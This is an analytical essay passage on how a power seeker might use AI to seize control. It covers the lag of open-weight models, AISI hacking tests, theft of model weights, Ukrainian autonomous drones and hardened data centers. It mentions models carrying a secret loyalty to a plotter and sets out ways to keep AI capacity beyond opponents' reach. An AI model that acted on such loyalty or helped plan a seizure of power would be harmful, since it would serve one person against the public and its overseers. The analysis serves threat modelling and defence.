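In August 2025 Epoch AI compared frontier models with open-weight models that fit on one gaming graphics card, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090, which cost less than $2,500. The small models trailed by 6.3 months on an index that combines several tests, and by 7.4 months on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. They trailed by 12.4 months on a ranking based on which answers users prefer.

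A small model can do well on one test and badly on another. Hunyuan 4B, from the Chinese company Tencent, has about 4 billion parameters, few enough to fit on a good phone. It scored 61% on GPQA-Diamond, about the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released nine months earlier. On MMLU-Pro, a broader test of knowledge, it scored 52% to Claude's 77%. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular tests, so the lag in real use may be longer than it estimates. Its calculation also assumes requests of about 8,000 tokens. An agent's longer records would take up more of the card's memory and leave room only for a smaller model.

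The best open-weight models need a whole server of accelerators, and they are closer to the frontier. Epoch AI estimated that they trailed by an average of four months from January to late May 2026, slightly more than the three months it had found for 2023 to 2025. For each day, its researchers compared the best open-weight model with the most recent frontier model that was not clearly better. This test is lenient because an open-weight model could score somewhat lower and still count as having caught up. When it had to score higher, the gap was six months.

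The gap in scores gives a third estimate. The open-weight models were 8 points behind on Epoch AI's index of general capability, and the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so they were behind by

8 ÷ 14 × 12 ≈ 7 months.

Open-weight models may be more than seven months behind the best closed models. They tend to do worse on private tests, which developers can't practise on, and the leading companies don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, found that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Part of that difference may arise because the outside companies that host Chinese models for the private tests run them badly. Doubling the range of four to seven months gives eight to fourteen months.

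These figures measure how long open-weight models take to reach a level that others have already reached, so the lag can be short even when the difference in ability is large. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) calculates that by June 2026 the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 had matched a score that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reached only 3.4 months earlier. Both scored 51 points on the index he used, while the best closed model at the time, Anthropic's Fable 5, scored 60.

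### The gap in hacking

Hacking is the most important ability in several coup scenarios. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measured how far open-weight models trail the best models at hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that in one of AISI's two kinds of test, a set of 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months before it, at every level of difficulty.

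The other test was a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Anthropic's Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. That left it about level with Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older than GLM-5.2. AISI couldn't tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill or had trouble following a long plan. Nobody was defending the simulated network, so a real one would probably be harder to attack.

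The overall gap of four to seven months was shorter than the six to ten months AISI had measured for most of 2025. AISI doesn't assume that the gap will keep shrinking, because two closed models released in April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen. AISI and its American counterpart later tested Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models at turning flaws in Google's Chrome browser into working attacks, and it failed at the hardest levels.

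### What could a model a year behind do?

At the end of 2026, a model a year behind the frontier is about as good as the frontier models of late 2025. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, those models beat experts with doctorates on open-ended questions in biology and chemistry, had begun to complete hacking tasks that normally require ten years of experience, and more than 40% of the time could finish software tasks that take a person an hour.

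A year-old model would still be good enough for jobs that don't get harder when someone else releases a better one, such as translating and sorting intercepted messages, compiling lists of opponents, writing letters to voters and handling routine paperwork. These jobs also get cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given level of test performance falls by a factor of five to ten each year, and that better algorithms alone cut it by a factor of about three. A surveillance system that needs 24,000 accelerators today might therefore need 8,000 of the same accelerators in a year and under 3,000 in two.

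Reliability is a problem, though. If a model fails at even a third of its hour-long tasks, someone has to check its work, and a power seeker who wants to govern without officials can't rely on them to do the checking. Having the model try again helps less when mistakes are hard to spot, such as arresting the wrong person, than when they are obvious, such as a program that won't run.

Other jobs depend on being ahead of the opposition:

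- **Hacking an army's weapons** requires flaws that the defenders haven't found and fixed. Defenders with a model several months newer have a good chance of finding them first.
- **AI research** could give the power seeker a lead over everyone else only if he starts near the front.
- **New weapons** are useful largely because opponents have no answer to them. An older model could help design drones like those that already exist, but so could anyone else's.

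An outdated model is less of a handicap against careless defenders. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) reports that the attackers who broke into the password company LastPass first exploited a flaw that could have been fixed more than two years earlier. A power seeker with a year-old model might be able to break into a provincial police database, even if he had no hope of breaking into the air force's systems.

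Small computers also limit how many agents he can run. By the estimates for today's models, one server with eight accelerators could run roughly 30 to 400 agents, depending on how long their records are. That is enough to advise a plotter or run a propaganda campaign, but far too few to replace a civil service. He could put one agent on each of 100,000 gaming cards, which would cost up to $250 million and leave opponents with no building to strike. But the agents would be weaker, and he would have to persuade or trick many people into hosting them.

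### Why a copy can't be recalled but needs chips

Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can copy it, share it and run it unmonitored. AISI points out that the developer can't withdraw the model or ban a user, and that users can often undo the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. The US government was able to take Fable 5 offline in June 2026 by sending a letter to Anthropic, because Anthropic controlled access to the model. No company has that control over GLM-5.2, which is open-weight.

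Open-weight models let a power seeker get around companies that won't cooperate. The Pentagon could not get Anthropic to allow mass surveillance of Americans, but an open-weight model has no supplier who can object. The drawback is that open-weight models are several months behind the best models.

Closed models can leak too. RAND counted one clear case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently. It cites a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024.

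According to RAND, anyone who obtains a copy still needs the model's architecture (the plan of how its weights fit together) and enough computing power to run it. A thief might be able to work out the architecture from the weights. Copies therefore protect a power seeker well against someone who deletes files or burns down one building, but hardly at all against someone who can deny him access to chips.

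### RAND's security levels

RAND's report sets out five security levels (SL1 to SL5) for protecting weights from theft. Each level is defined by the attackers it should stop and includes the protections of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | An example of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and attacks aimed at nobody in particular | Staff need more than a password to log in |
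| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights stay on servers and off staff computers |
| SL3 | Criminal gangs, industrial spies and disloyal employees | Staff can use the weights only through software that makes copying hard |
| SL4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights are stored on a network with no outside connection |

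RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5. RAND interviewed more than 30 experts, who largely agreed about the lower security levels but disagreed about the top two. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, and others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

The leading companies seem to have advanced by about one level since then. In May 2025 Lisa Thiergart, who helps lead an industry group working on SL5, guessed that most of them were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, added that some were much further behind and that researchers still sometimes kept weights on their laptops. By 2026 *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter article, put the leading companies at roughly SL3. Both are outside judgments, because companies publish little about their defences. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, for example,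 leaves out some details to avoid helping attackers.

SL5 is still some way off. The first version of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) came out in May and focuses on what companies must plan years ahead, such as buildings and hardware. Thiergart said it was unclear whether a company could run its models for users at all under SL5. A power seeker would have the same difficulty, because agents that hack, spy or persuade people need connections to the outside world.

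The online post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that an AI company's model weights are no safer than the cloud companies that host them. If so, the head of a cloud company might be able to take a frontier model that the cloud company could not have built itself.

Most of these protections assume that the thief is a foreigner, a criminal or a junior employee, but power seekers are often none of these. RAND's list of ways to steal weights does include an armed break-in and a military takeover. RAND also warns that weights will be much harder to protect in countries whose intelligence services have a history of operating against domestic targets. A head of state might simply order the company to hand over its weights.

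A chief executive already has access to the model weights and usually appoints the people in charge of security. Anthropic's rules for managing risk, the Responsible Scaling Policy, originally required stricter protection against theft once a model reached certain dangerous capabilities. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the third version requires protection against insiders and recommends that the whole industry guard against insiders as senior as the chief executive. Other companies don't have to follow the recommendation, and it is hard to see who inside a company would enforce it against a determined boss.

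### Do copies help the power seeker or his opponents?

Each copy of the weights that someone else holds weakens the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues worry about. If a concerned engineer gave the weights to the army, or a rival company stole them, the power seeker would face opponents with the same model.

So he would want a few well-hidden copies for himself and none for anyone else. Strong security helps keep copies from others. RAND's higher security levels cut the number of people who can reach the weights, and some of its experts wanted that number to be in the low tens. This makes it harder for spies to steal a model, but also harder for a whistleblower to get a copy out, and fewer people would notice if the boss was misusing the model.

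Opponents who got hold of a copy of the model might not be able to trust it. If the model has a secret loyalty to the power seeker, each copy has it too, and an army that relied on a stolen copy could get advice that helps the power seeker. Opponents would be safer with a model from an unconnected company, even a slightly worse one.

Under present conditions, exclusive access doesn't last long. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that first place on Epoch AI's index has changed hands 17 times since February 2024. Each stay at the top typically lasts about seven weeks, and the frontier rises by only about 2 points in that time. A company leader who planned a coup around such a lead would have to act within weeks, and the lead might be too small to matter. But the index covers only models that outsiders can test, so a company that kept its best model for itself could be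 much further ahead than anyone else knew.

A stolen copy also goes out of date, and to keep up, a thief needs the methods for building the next model. These are harder to guard than weights because, according to a later RAND report, they exist in code, documents and people's heads, and can leak through a conversation or a glance at a screen. Such leaks help rivals catch up with a company leader, but they do little for an outside group, which couldn't afford to train a new model even if it knew how.

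Theft of model weights may matter less outside the United States. According to the online article *Securing AI from exfiltration*, most of the frontier Chinese models known to outsiders are open-weight. A Chinese company leader who published his best model would have no exclusive access to lose, but plotters everywhere could also get the model.

### If everyone has the same model

Suppose the government, the rival companies and the power seeker all have copies of the best model and differ only in how many accelerators they have. If the power seeker heads a company with 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Epoch AI's figure for OpenAI in May 2026, and the government has 100,000 of its own, he can run 17 times as many agents as the government.

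How much this matters depends on the job. Suppose each attempt at a task, such as finding a way into a particular system, has a 1% chance of working, and the government can afford 100 attempts a day. Its chance of succeeding at least once that day is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

With 1,700 attempts, the power seeker is almost certain to succeed, but the government will probably succeed within a day or two anyway. His extra chips matter far more if the task is much harder. With a 0.01% chance of success per attempt, the government's daily chance is about 1% and his is about 16%. If the model can't do the task at all, neither side gains from trying again. Real attempts also tend to fail for the same reasons, so extra attempts help less than this calculation suggests.

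Many hacking tasks are cheap to attempt. AISI estimated that a full run of its simulated attack, using 100 million tokens, cost about $46 with GLM-5.2. A thousand runs would cost about $46,000, which any government and many criminal gangs can afford. If a plot depends on a single break-in, having the same model brings attacker and defender close to equal, although the attacker can choose when to act and needs only one unfixed flaw.

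Mass surveillance and administration are different, because the side with 17 times the chips can do 17 times as much of either. Shutting down the power seeker's data centers would remove his one remaining advantage. Opponents would have to stop about 94% of his computing to bring him down to the government's level, although a much smaller loss might break a system already running at full capacity.

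The power seeker's opponents could also find more chips, because everyone else together had about six to nine times as much computing as OpenAI at the end of 2025. If the other companies sided with the government and could run the same model, the power seeker would be heavily outnumbered without anyone attacking a building. If he were the president, he might be able to order those companies to work for him, and equal access to the model would then do little for his opponents.

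Governments could arrange this in advance by requiring the leading companies to deposit copies of their best models with an independent body, such as a court or a committee of the legislature. Each deposit would create another place from which a model could be stolen. The body would also need accelerators to run the models, at a site that neither the companies nor the president controlled. Russia's order that private data centers reserve a tenth of their capacity for state use is a rough precedent, though the Russian government decides who gets that capacity.

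## Can drones and robots fight without a data link?

Drones and robots can carry their own computers, so a power seeker might depend less on data centers for fighting than for spying or administration. The war in Ukraine is the best evidence of how well such weapons fight without a data link. Both armies jam the radio and satellite signals that drones use, and both have added onboard software to keep their drones working when the signals fail.

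Jamming cuts a drone off from its pilot, usually a soldier watching its camera on a screen. Most of these drones would keep flying if every data center in the country shut down, since the link between pilot and drone may not involve one. But a shutdown would hurt a power seeker who had replaced his pilots with AI agents in a data center so that he needed fewer loyal soldiers. His drones would then have only their own software to guide them, like jammed drones in Ukraine.

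Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government, has studied these drones for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (CSIS, March 2025) draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and drone makers. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (CSIS, April 2026) relies on public documents, Russian Telegram channels and interviews with Ukrainian soldiers. Many of the figures in both papers come from companies that want to sell their weapons or from an army describing its enemy's weapons.

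### Flying without satellite navigation

A well-equipped drone can now find its way without GPS. Its software can estimate how far it has flown by tracking how the ground moves beneath its cameras, or compare camera images with stored satellite maps. Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst in a Ukrainian drone regiment, told Business Insider that some drones follow a route this way without a pilot, according to HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo* (August 2026).

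Navigation by camera is limited by height, because cameras pick out fewer landmarks from higher up. The American drone maker Skydio told CSIS that its software at first worked only below 30 metres and now works up to 300 metres. Ukraine's long-range drones have to cross a strip of Russian jamming about 60 km wide. They follow routes of more than 1,000 points and check their position against terrain data that their crews load before take-off.

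Navigating without GPS and locking onto a target take very little computing. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, an independent American study from June 2025, lists both among the tasks that need no significant processing power, memory or connection to a data cloud. CSIS's two reports mention the same small Nvidia computer, the Jetson Orin, in a German reconnaissance drone and a Russian attack drone. Depending on the version, it draws roughly 7 to 60 watts, compared with about 1,500 for a data center accelerator and its share of the cooling.

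Makers have tested some drones under jamming. In 2024 the American company Shield AI flew its V-BAT reconnaissance drone against seven powerful jammers at a Ukrainian test range, and the company says the drone passed. On a later flight it went 95 km into contested territory and found a Russian air defence battery, which Ukraine then hit with rockets. But the drone reported the battery's position to people, who ordered the strike, so the flight tested only navigation and communication.

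### Holding a target in the last kilometre

In what Ukrainian soldiers call "last-mile navigation", the pilot marks a target on the video feed, and the drone's software then follows it and steers until impact. This helps because the signal often fails near the end of the flight, when the drone comes within range of a small jammer or drops behind a hill. The Hornet, a strike drone Ukraine uses, can lose its satellite link just by diving steeply, according to Zhluktenko.

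CSIS reports that last-mile navigation software raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. Several Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed on these figures in interviews, but the figures didn't come from a controlled trial. Pilots told CSIS that highly skilled operators hit 30–50% of the time without the software, so the hit rate with it is roughly double theirs. A hit means only that the drone reached the tank or trench, and it may still miss the weak point it has to strike to destroy the target.

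CSIS adds that units often need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. This is mostly the same finding in another form, because the average number of drones per hit is 1 divided by the hit rate:

1 ÷ 0.12 ≈ 8.3 and 1 ÷ 0.75 ≈ 1.3.

These drones fly themselves only briefly. Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians* puts the distance at the final 100 to 1,000 metres, which takes 4 to 36 seconds at 100 km/h. ZIR, a Ukrainian maker, claims its system can operate alone for up to 3 km, or just under two minutes at that speed. Some larger drones with this guidance strike more than 100 km behind the front, according to The Strategist, a publication of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, but they attack targets that a person has marked.

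It is unclear how many drones have the software. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5% of the roughly 2 million it built that year. McAuliffe (2026), in *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, found no reliable count and thought drones with autonomous functions were still a small share. But CSIS reports that every mass-produced version of Russia's cheap Molniya drone has simple last-mile guidance, and that Russia launched about 2,200 of one version in September 2025 alone. Price is not much of an obstacle. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law told CSIS that its guidance module costs $50 to $100.

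Last-mile navigation would help a power seeker whose experienced pilots refused to fly for him. Pilots can learn to use it in 30 minutes to a day, so he could train replacements even after losing his data centers. He would still need someone to choose each target.

### Searching for and choosing targets

Zhluktenko said that every Ukrainian system now in use keeps people heavily involved, especially in choosing targets. CSIS thinks Russia has probably gone further toward autonomy with its V2U drone, which carries a warhead of up to 3 kg and flies 40 to 60 km. Ukrainian specialists who examined captured V2Us found modems in drones from June and July 2025 but none in drones from October and November. Without a modem, the drone has no signal for an enemy to jam, and no pilot can steer it.

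A missing modem doesn't prove that the drone chooses its own targets, since a weapon can also fly to coordinates entered before launch. CSIS's stronger evidence is that the V2U carries a Jetson Orin computer and image-recognition software trained to pick out vehicles, infrastructure and people. CSIS also cites a May 2025 case in which seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting vehicles and civilians, circled and attacked. But V2Us captured in the following two months had modems, so a person may have been involved in the attack.

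According to McAuliffe, software chose the exact point to hit in a July 2026 strike in Zaporizhzhia. That is a smaller step than choosing whom to attack, but it takes one more decision away from the pilot.

Many specialists doubt that armies should let drones search for and attack targets on their own. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* (September 2026) said that a drone flying 200 km by itself could develop an error on the way and threaten its own side's troops or civilians. He expected operators to keep guiding drones to the right area first. Valle's *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (2026), published in a Norwegian engineering magazine, similarly argues that full autonomy may be technically possible but is hardly desirable militarily. Bondar herself said at the end of November 2026 that drones needing little or no human help had not yet lived up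 to their promise, according to Defense Daily's *Former Ukrainian Adviser Says Drones Still Lack Full Autonomy*.

A power seeker might accept errors that a regular army wouldn't. CSIS says Russia has kept using and modifying the V2U drone despite civilian casualties. But killing bystanders in his own capital could turn undecided soldiers and officials against him, when he needs them to stand aside.

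### Flying in groups and changing the plan

Ukrainian observers have seen V2Us flying in groups of six or seven. CSIS reports that when air defences shoot one down, the others take evasive action and then regroup. They don't seem to coordinate by radio. CSIS suspects that each drone's cameras recognise markings on the others' wings, but can't confirm it.

Other claims about swarms are harder to accept. Since 2021 the Russian company Kronshtadt has promoted an aircraft that would direct up to ten smaller drones and reassign their tasks in flight, but CSIS found no evidence that anyone has used it in combat. The KSE Institute (2025), a research centre in Kyiv, wrote that Ukraine was already fielding drones with "swarm intelligence", but CSIS had described only small experiments earlier that year. Hauschild (2026) reported in *Race to build drone swarms could decide Ukraine, says Petraeus* that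 David Petraeus, a former head of the CIA, was still talking about swarms in September 2026 as something both sides were racing to get.

Onboard software is weakest at changing a mission's purpose. Shield AI's software can alter a route to avoid a hazard, and the V2Us that left their route in May 2025 may have switched targets. Neither system can decide that an attack no longer makes sense because the enemy has surrendered or a bridge is needed intact. People plan missions before take-off. An operator of the Lyutyi, a Ukrainian long-range drone, told CSIS that analysts he never meets send him a 15-to-20-page plan for each mission, covering air defences and the flight minute by minute. If AI agents wrote such plans for a power seeker, shutting them down would leave him with only the missions they had already planned.

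### Ground robots and humanoids

Ground robots are further from autonomy than drones are, because they have to get past ditches, rubble and trees. The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* reports that Ukraine's ground robots completed more than 22,000 missions in the first quarter of 2026, but these robots are not autonomous. In December 2024 Ukraine attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and drones and no infantry, and people controlled the machines remotely. CSIS found that Ukrainian companies had barely begun to explore autonomous navigation on the ground.

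A data center shutdown would stop robots like these only if AI agents had replaced their human drivers.

Humanoid robots need more demanding software, which has to turn images and spoken or written instructions into movements many times a second. Makers differ on where they run it. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics, announced in March 2025, ran its main model in a data center and a smaller part on the robot. Three months later the company released a version that runs entirely on the robot and needs no network, though it considered the original more capable. Figure, an American company, says its Helix model also runs entirely on the robot's own chips. These companies have demonstrated household tasks such as folding clothes and putting away groceries, which are very different from guarding a ministry against intruders. Company demonstrations are also weak evidence of how robots behave when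 something goes wrong.

### What onboard software leaves unsolved

**Telling friend from foe.** In Ukraine, a pilot can send a drone across the front line, where most military vehicles belong to the enemy. A coup has no such line, and both sides would have the same tanks and uniforms in a city full of civilians. ZIR's software can classify an object as infantry, a car or a tank, but it can't identify which side a tank belongs to. Molniya's guidance follows an object that moves and stands out from its background, without classifying it. The power seeker could paint markings on his vehicles, but opponents could soon copy them.

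The power seeker could avoid the problem by sending drones to a place where he wanted everything destroyed, such as an airbase loyal to the government. During Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb in June 2025, drones launched from trucks attacked parked Russian bombers, and Ukraine says AI helped some that lost their signal continue to their targets. A similar attack could cripple a loyal air force on the first day of a coup, but it would be little use if he wanted to occupy a government building.

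A power seeker couldn't call back drones that had no radios, even if the brigade he had sent them to attack surrendered or changed sides. At 60 km/h, a drone with the V2U's range would be in the air for an hour at most, but in that time it could kill people who had just agreed to join him.

Opponents of a coup would also have trouble controlling drones that have no data link. Davidson and colleagues want autonomous weapons to have a remote off-switch, but it would not work on a drone without a receiver. Engineers could instead build weapons that work only while they keep receiving a permission signal. Jamming would disable these weapons, so an army fighting a capable enemy would probably refuse them. A code entered before launch is more practical. VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian targeting system, needs a PIN before each mission, which stops an enemy from using the targeting function on captured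 drones. In a coup, whoever held the codes could keep using the weapons without any data center.

Ukraine's Delta system collects tens of terabytes of video, sound and text a day and shows commanders where the enemy is on a digital map. AI does a growing share of the analysis, though CSIS reports that it uses so much computing power that the defence ministry reserves some of this analysis for footage that people find hard to interpret. An interviewee estimated that Griselda, a tool that sorts intercepted messages, reduces the human work by 99%. If that is right, a power seeker who lost such a tool would need 100 times as many analysts to do the same work. His drones could still hit the targets people gave them, but he would be much slower to find new ones.

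Recognition software gets worse as opponents change their camouflage and decoys, so Ukrainian engineers keep retraining it. Zvook, a network of microphones that detects drones and missiles by their sound, needs about a week of recordings to learn a new type of weapon. Its engineers then update every station remotely.

But this retraining doesn't seem to need a large data center. Ukrainian developers mostly use small models trained on small datasets, and Kronshtadt advertises a retraining system for units in the field. A power seeker could probably retrain his drones' software on a few servers and load it by cable. He would need engineers, who might be harder to replace than the computers, and fresh footage.

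### What could continue after the data centers went dark?

The estimates below are rough judgments based on the evidence from Ukraine. They assume that the power seeker already has the weapons and that his opponents have shut down all his data centers.

| Part of the seizure | Without data centers | How long it could last |
|---|---|---|
| Drones steered by AI agents in a data center | Stops, except for attacks in their last stretch | Seconds to minutes |
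| Attacks on targets that people choose | Continues almost as before | Weeks or months, while drones and willing pilots last |
| Drones hunting alone in a set area | Continues, with many mistakes | About an hour per flight, and perhaps days before the targets have moved |
| Ground robots with human drivers | Continues over local radio links | As long as the drivers stay and can charge the robots |
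| Finding new targets through mass surveillance | Mostly stops | Existing lists stay useful for days |
| Controlling streets and buildings without soldiers | Mostly stops | Hours, if it works at all |

In September 2025 Russia launched 2,200 Molniya drones, or about 73 a day. At that rate, a stockpile of 10,000 would last more than four months. The stockpile would matter most if people loyal to the power seeker already held it, since opponents could otherwise seize it.

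Armies differ in how many such weapons they have. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler 2026) uses autonomous drones to illustrate eight bottlenecks that slow the Pentagon's adoption of AI. *Learning Without Bleeding* (Lee and Bondar 2026) reports that China's armed forces are studying the war closely and changing their training, purchases and equipment in response. A general in either country would probably have more autonomous weapons available in 2030 than now.

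Without data centers, though, he would need many more people. To keep 200 drones in the air around the clock, with one pilot each and three shifts a day, he would need 600 pilots, plus crews to launch and repair the drones. The pilots alone would be ten times as many as the 60 soldiers who deposed the president of Dahomey. Any pilot or crew member could refuse an order or warn the other side. Drones that find and attack targets on their own would need fewer people, but he couldn't trust them near his own troops.

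## Can data centers be hardened and powered off the grid?

A power seeker would want to protect his data centers, because without them he would need many more people to fight and govern for him. Governments and companies are already adding protections he could use, mostly because they fear foreign drones or don't want to wait for a grid connection. Each protection works against only some opponents. For example, a concrete roof helps against a drone but not against a gas company that stops supplying the site's power plant.

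### Stronger buildings and bunkers

Russia drew up guidelines for protecting data centers after Ukrainian drones struck five of them between October 8 and 18. Kyiv Independent's *Russian ministry recommends underground data centers following Ukrainian drone strikes* reports that the digital ministry sorted sites into three tiers, with the top tier covering those whose loss could disrupt key government functions for an hour or more. The guidelines recommend making existing sites harder to see from the air and adding reinforced structures, radio jamming and drone defences. Strategic sites still under construction should go underground or into bunkers, according to The Insider's *Russian government urges strategic data centers to move underground*. Operators have already begun putting up nets, but they have not had time to build bunkers.

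The cheaper protections are affordable. In TechRadar's *Russia wants to camouflage its data centers to stop them being bombed* (2026), the investor Roman Chustuzian suggests that shelters, nets, sensors and duplicate connections might add 5% to 10% to a site's cost, while a strike could destroy 87% of its value. At the higher price, the protection pays for itself if the chance of such a strike is above

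10 ÷ 87 ≈ 11%,

assuming that the protection always works, which is optimistic.

A nuclear-hardened underground data center costs over $2,000 per square foot to build, according to Larry Hall, who owns a bunker property company in Kansas and is cited in Semafor's *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war*. That is twice the price of building above ground. But most of the cost of an AI campus is servers and networks, which account for $26 billion of the $38 billion per gigawatt that Epoch AI estimates. If burial doubled the other $12 billion, the total would rise by about a third, to $50 billion.

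Hall's price may not apply to the largest campuses, which are harder to bury. But 100,000 ordinary agents would probably need only 4 to 75 MW, and a government could more plausibly bury a site that size. The governor of Kemerovo, a Siberian coal region, has proposed putting data centers in old open-pit mines and quarries instead. The pit walls would shield a building from the side, but drones could still reach its roof.

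### Air defence and jamming

After Iran damaged Amazon's data centers in the Gulf, Chris McGuire, a technology official under President Biden, suggested that new data centers there might need missile defence, according to Fortune (2026). But attacking them costs little. Joe Dominguez, who runs the American power company Constellation, asked in Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* (2026) who would insure a $20 billion facility that a $5,000 drone could take out.

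Even defences that stopped 95% of drones may not be enough. An attacker who sent 100 drones, for $500,000 in total, would still get about five through, and a few were enough to disable Amazon's buildings. Brookings warned in August 2026 that reinforced or underground buildings, jamming and air defence are all costly and may not reliably stop sustained swarms of cheap drones. They may also fail to protect the power infrastructure a site depends on. Jamming does little against drones that navigate by camera and carry no radio.

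Companies can put up nets against drones, but in the United States they generally may not jam radio signals or shoot drones down. A president or a general could give a data center air defence, while a company leader would have to ask the government for it.

### Military bases

In March 2026 the US Army conditionally chose two companies to build commercial data centers on its land, Carlyle at Fort Bliss in Texas and CyrusOne at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. The Army expects the Fort Bliss site to open in fiscal year 2027 and the Dugway site in 2029 (U.S. Army, *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers*, 2026). The companies will pay for the sites and run them. In exchange for the land, the Army gets access to computing power (Task & Purpose, *Army plans to host new commercial data centers*).

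In November the Army offered land on nine more bases and said it would reject data center bids that didn't include power plants. *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects* (Cook, 2026) reports that a site must restore its power within an hour of a grid failure and keep it on for at least 14 days. New Pentagon rules will require most bases to operate for three months without outside supplies.

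A data center on a military base may have no soldiers guarding it. The U.S. Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Frequently Asked Questions*, which covers a similar plan for five air bases, says the Air Force will try to move the fence so that staff can reach the site without going through base security. The Air Force also wants first claim on the data center's electricity during a blackout, so the base could take power from the computers. One proposed parcel at Fort Hood is within half a mile of homes and businesses, although the MAIM proposal recommends building far from cities.

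### Duplicate sites

A duplicate data center in another region protects against the loss of any one site. The Foreign Policy Research Institute wants the US government to designate "National Compute Nodes" in several regions. These would have priority for transformers and electricity, and physical defences like those of major ports and air bases. American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) also recommends more data centers as backup, which would require faster permits and more power generation.

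When Russian missiles hit Ukraine's command infrastructure, Ukraine quickly moved intelligence and targeting data to cloud systems and kept operating with little disruption, according to the institute. A power seeker moving his AI to a second site would also need spare accelerators there. Keeping a full duplicate idle would double his costs, so he might prefer to spread the work over many sites that are all in use.

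### Private power plants

Companies are building gas plants beside their data centers because a new grid connection can take as long as seven years, according to *Bypassing the Grid*, a report by Cleanview, which tracks energy projects. In June 2026, Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* counted four American sites that had their own plants, with a combined capacity of 2 GW. xAI's Memphis sites accounted for 1.5 GW of that. A Vantage site in Virginia got all its electricity from eight gas turbines, though Vantage plans to connect it to the grid eventually.

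By October, off-grid gas plants for data centers had 4.9 GW of capacity operating, 15.8 GW under construction and more than 115 GW planned, according to Newsroom America's *Data center developers plan more than 100 off-grid gas plants* (2026). Thomas (2026) reports in *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW* that Anthropic has become one of the largest buyers of this power. Many of the planned plants may never open. Manufacturers quote waits of five to seven years for large turbines, so some developers use generators on trailers or engines originally designed for aircraft and ships.

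A private power plant protects a data center from regional blackouts and from being disconnected by its utility. But the data center then depends on its gas supplier and on the officials who grant permits. New Mexico blocked a pipeline that would have fuelled a 2.45 GW plant for one of OpenAI's Stargate sites. In New Jersey, Nebius, which supplies computing to Microsoft, has struggled to get an air permit for a 400 MW plant.

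Officials have had less success with plants already running. xAI has used gas turbines in Memphis since 2024, some of them without permits, and is still fighting lawsuits over them.

The plants also make data centers easier to find. Analysts linked a 7.5 GW gas plant in Texas to Amazon through air permits, construction permits and satellite images, according to Gulf News' *AI data centers drive off-grid gas boom, rivaling Mexico’s power capacity*. Running without the grid is also difficult, because a lone plant must match the computers' demand from second to second, with no other power stations to absorb sudden changes. SemiAnalysis, a chip and data center research firm, lists off-grid operation among six main challenges, alongside financing, permits, fuel, equipment and workers.

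Batteries alone could hardly power a site for long. To run a 100 MW site for the Army's 14 days, they would have to store

100 MW × 24 hours × 14 days = 33,600 MWh.

That is about eleven times the capacity that California's Moss Landing battery plant, one of the world's largest, had before a fire damaged it in 2025.

Nuclear microreactors would protect a site much longer, but they aren't available yet. The Army's Janus Program is considering nine bases for them, possibly by 2030, according to Nuclear News' *U.S. Army chooses nine sites for possible microreactor by 2030* (2025). Microreactors typically produce up to about 20 MW, enough for 100,000 agents by the lower estimates, and their designers expect them to run for years without new fuel.

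### What a bunker still needs

Burying a data center doesn't make it self-sufficient. The delays in the table are rough judgments for a site with ordinary stocks.

| What the site needs | Why a bunker still needs it | When losing it would hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Network link | Agents work through computers and people elsewhere | At once, unless a backup works |
| Cooling | Heat has to reach the surface | Within minutes or hours |
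| Staff | People repair the machines and run the power plant | Within days |
| Fuel | Generators and turbines burn it continuously | Days to weeks |
| Spare parts | Chips, pumps and power supplies break | Weeks to months |

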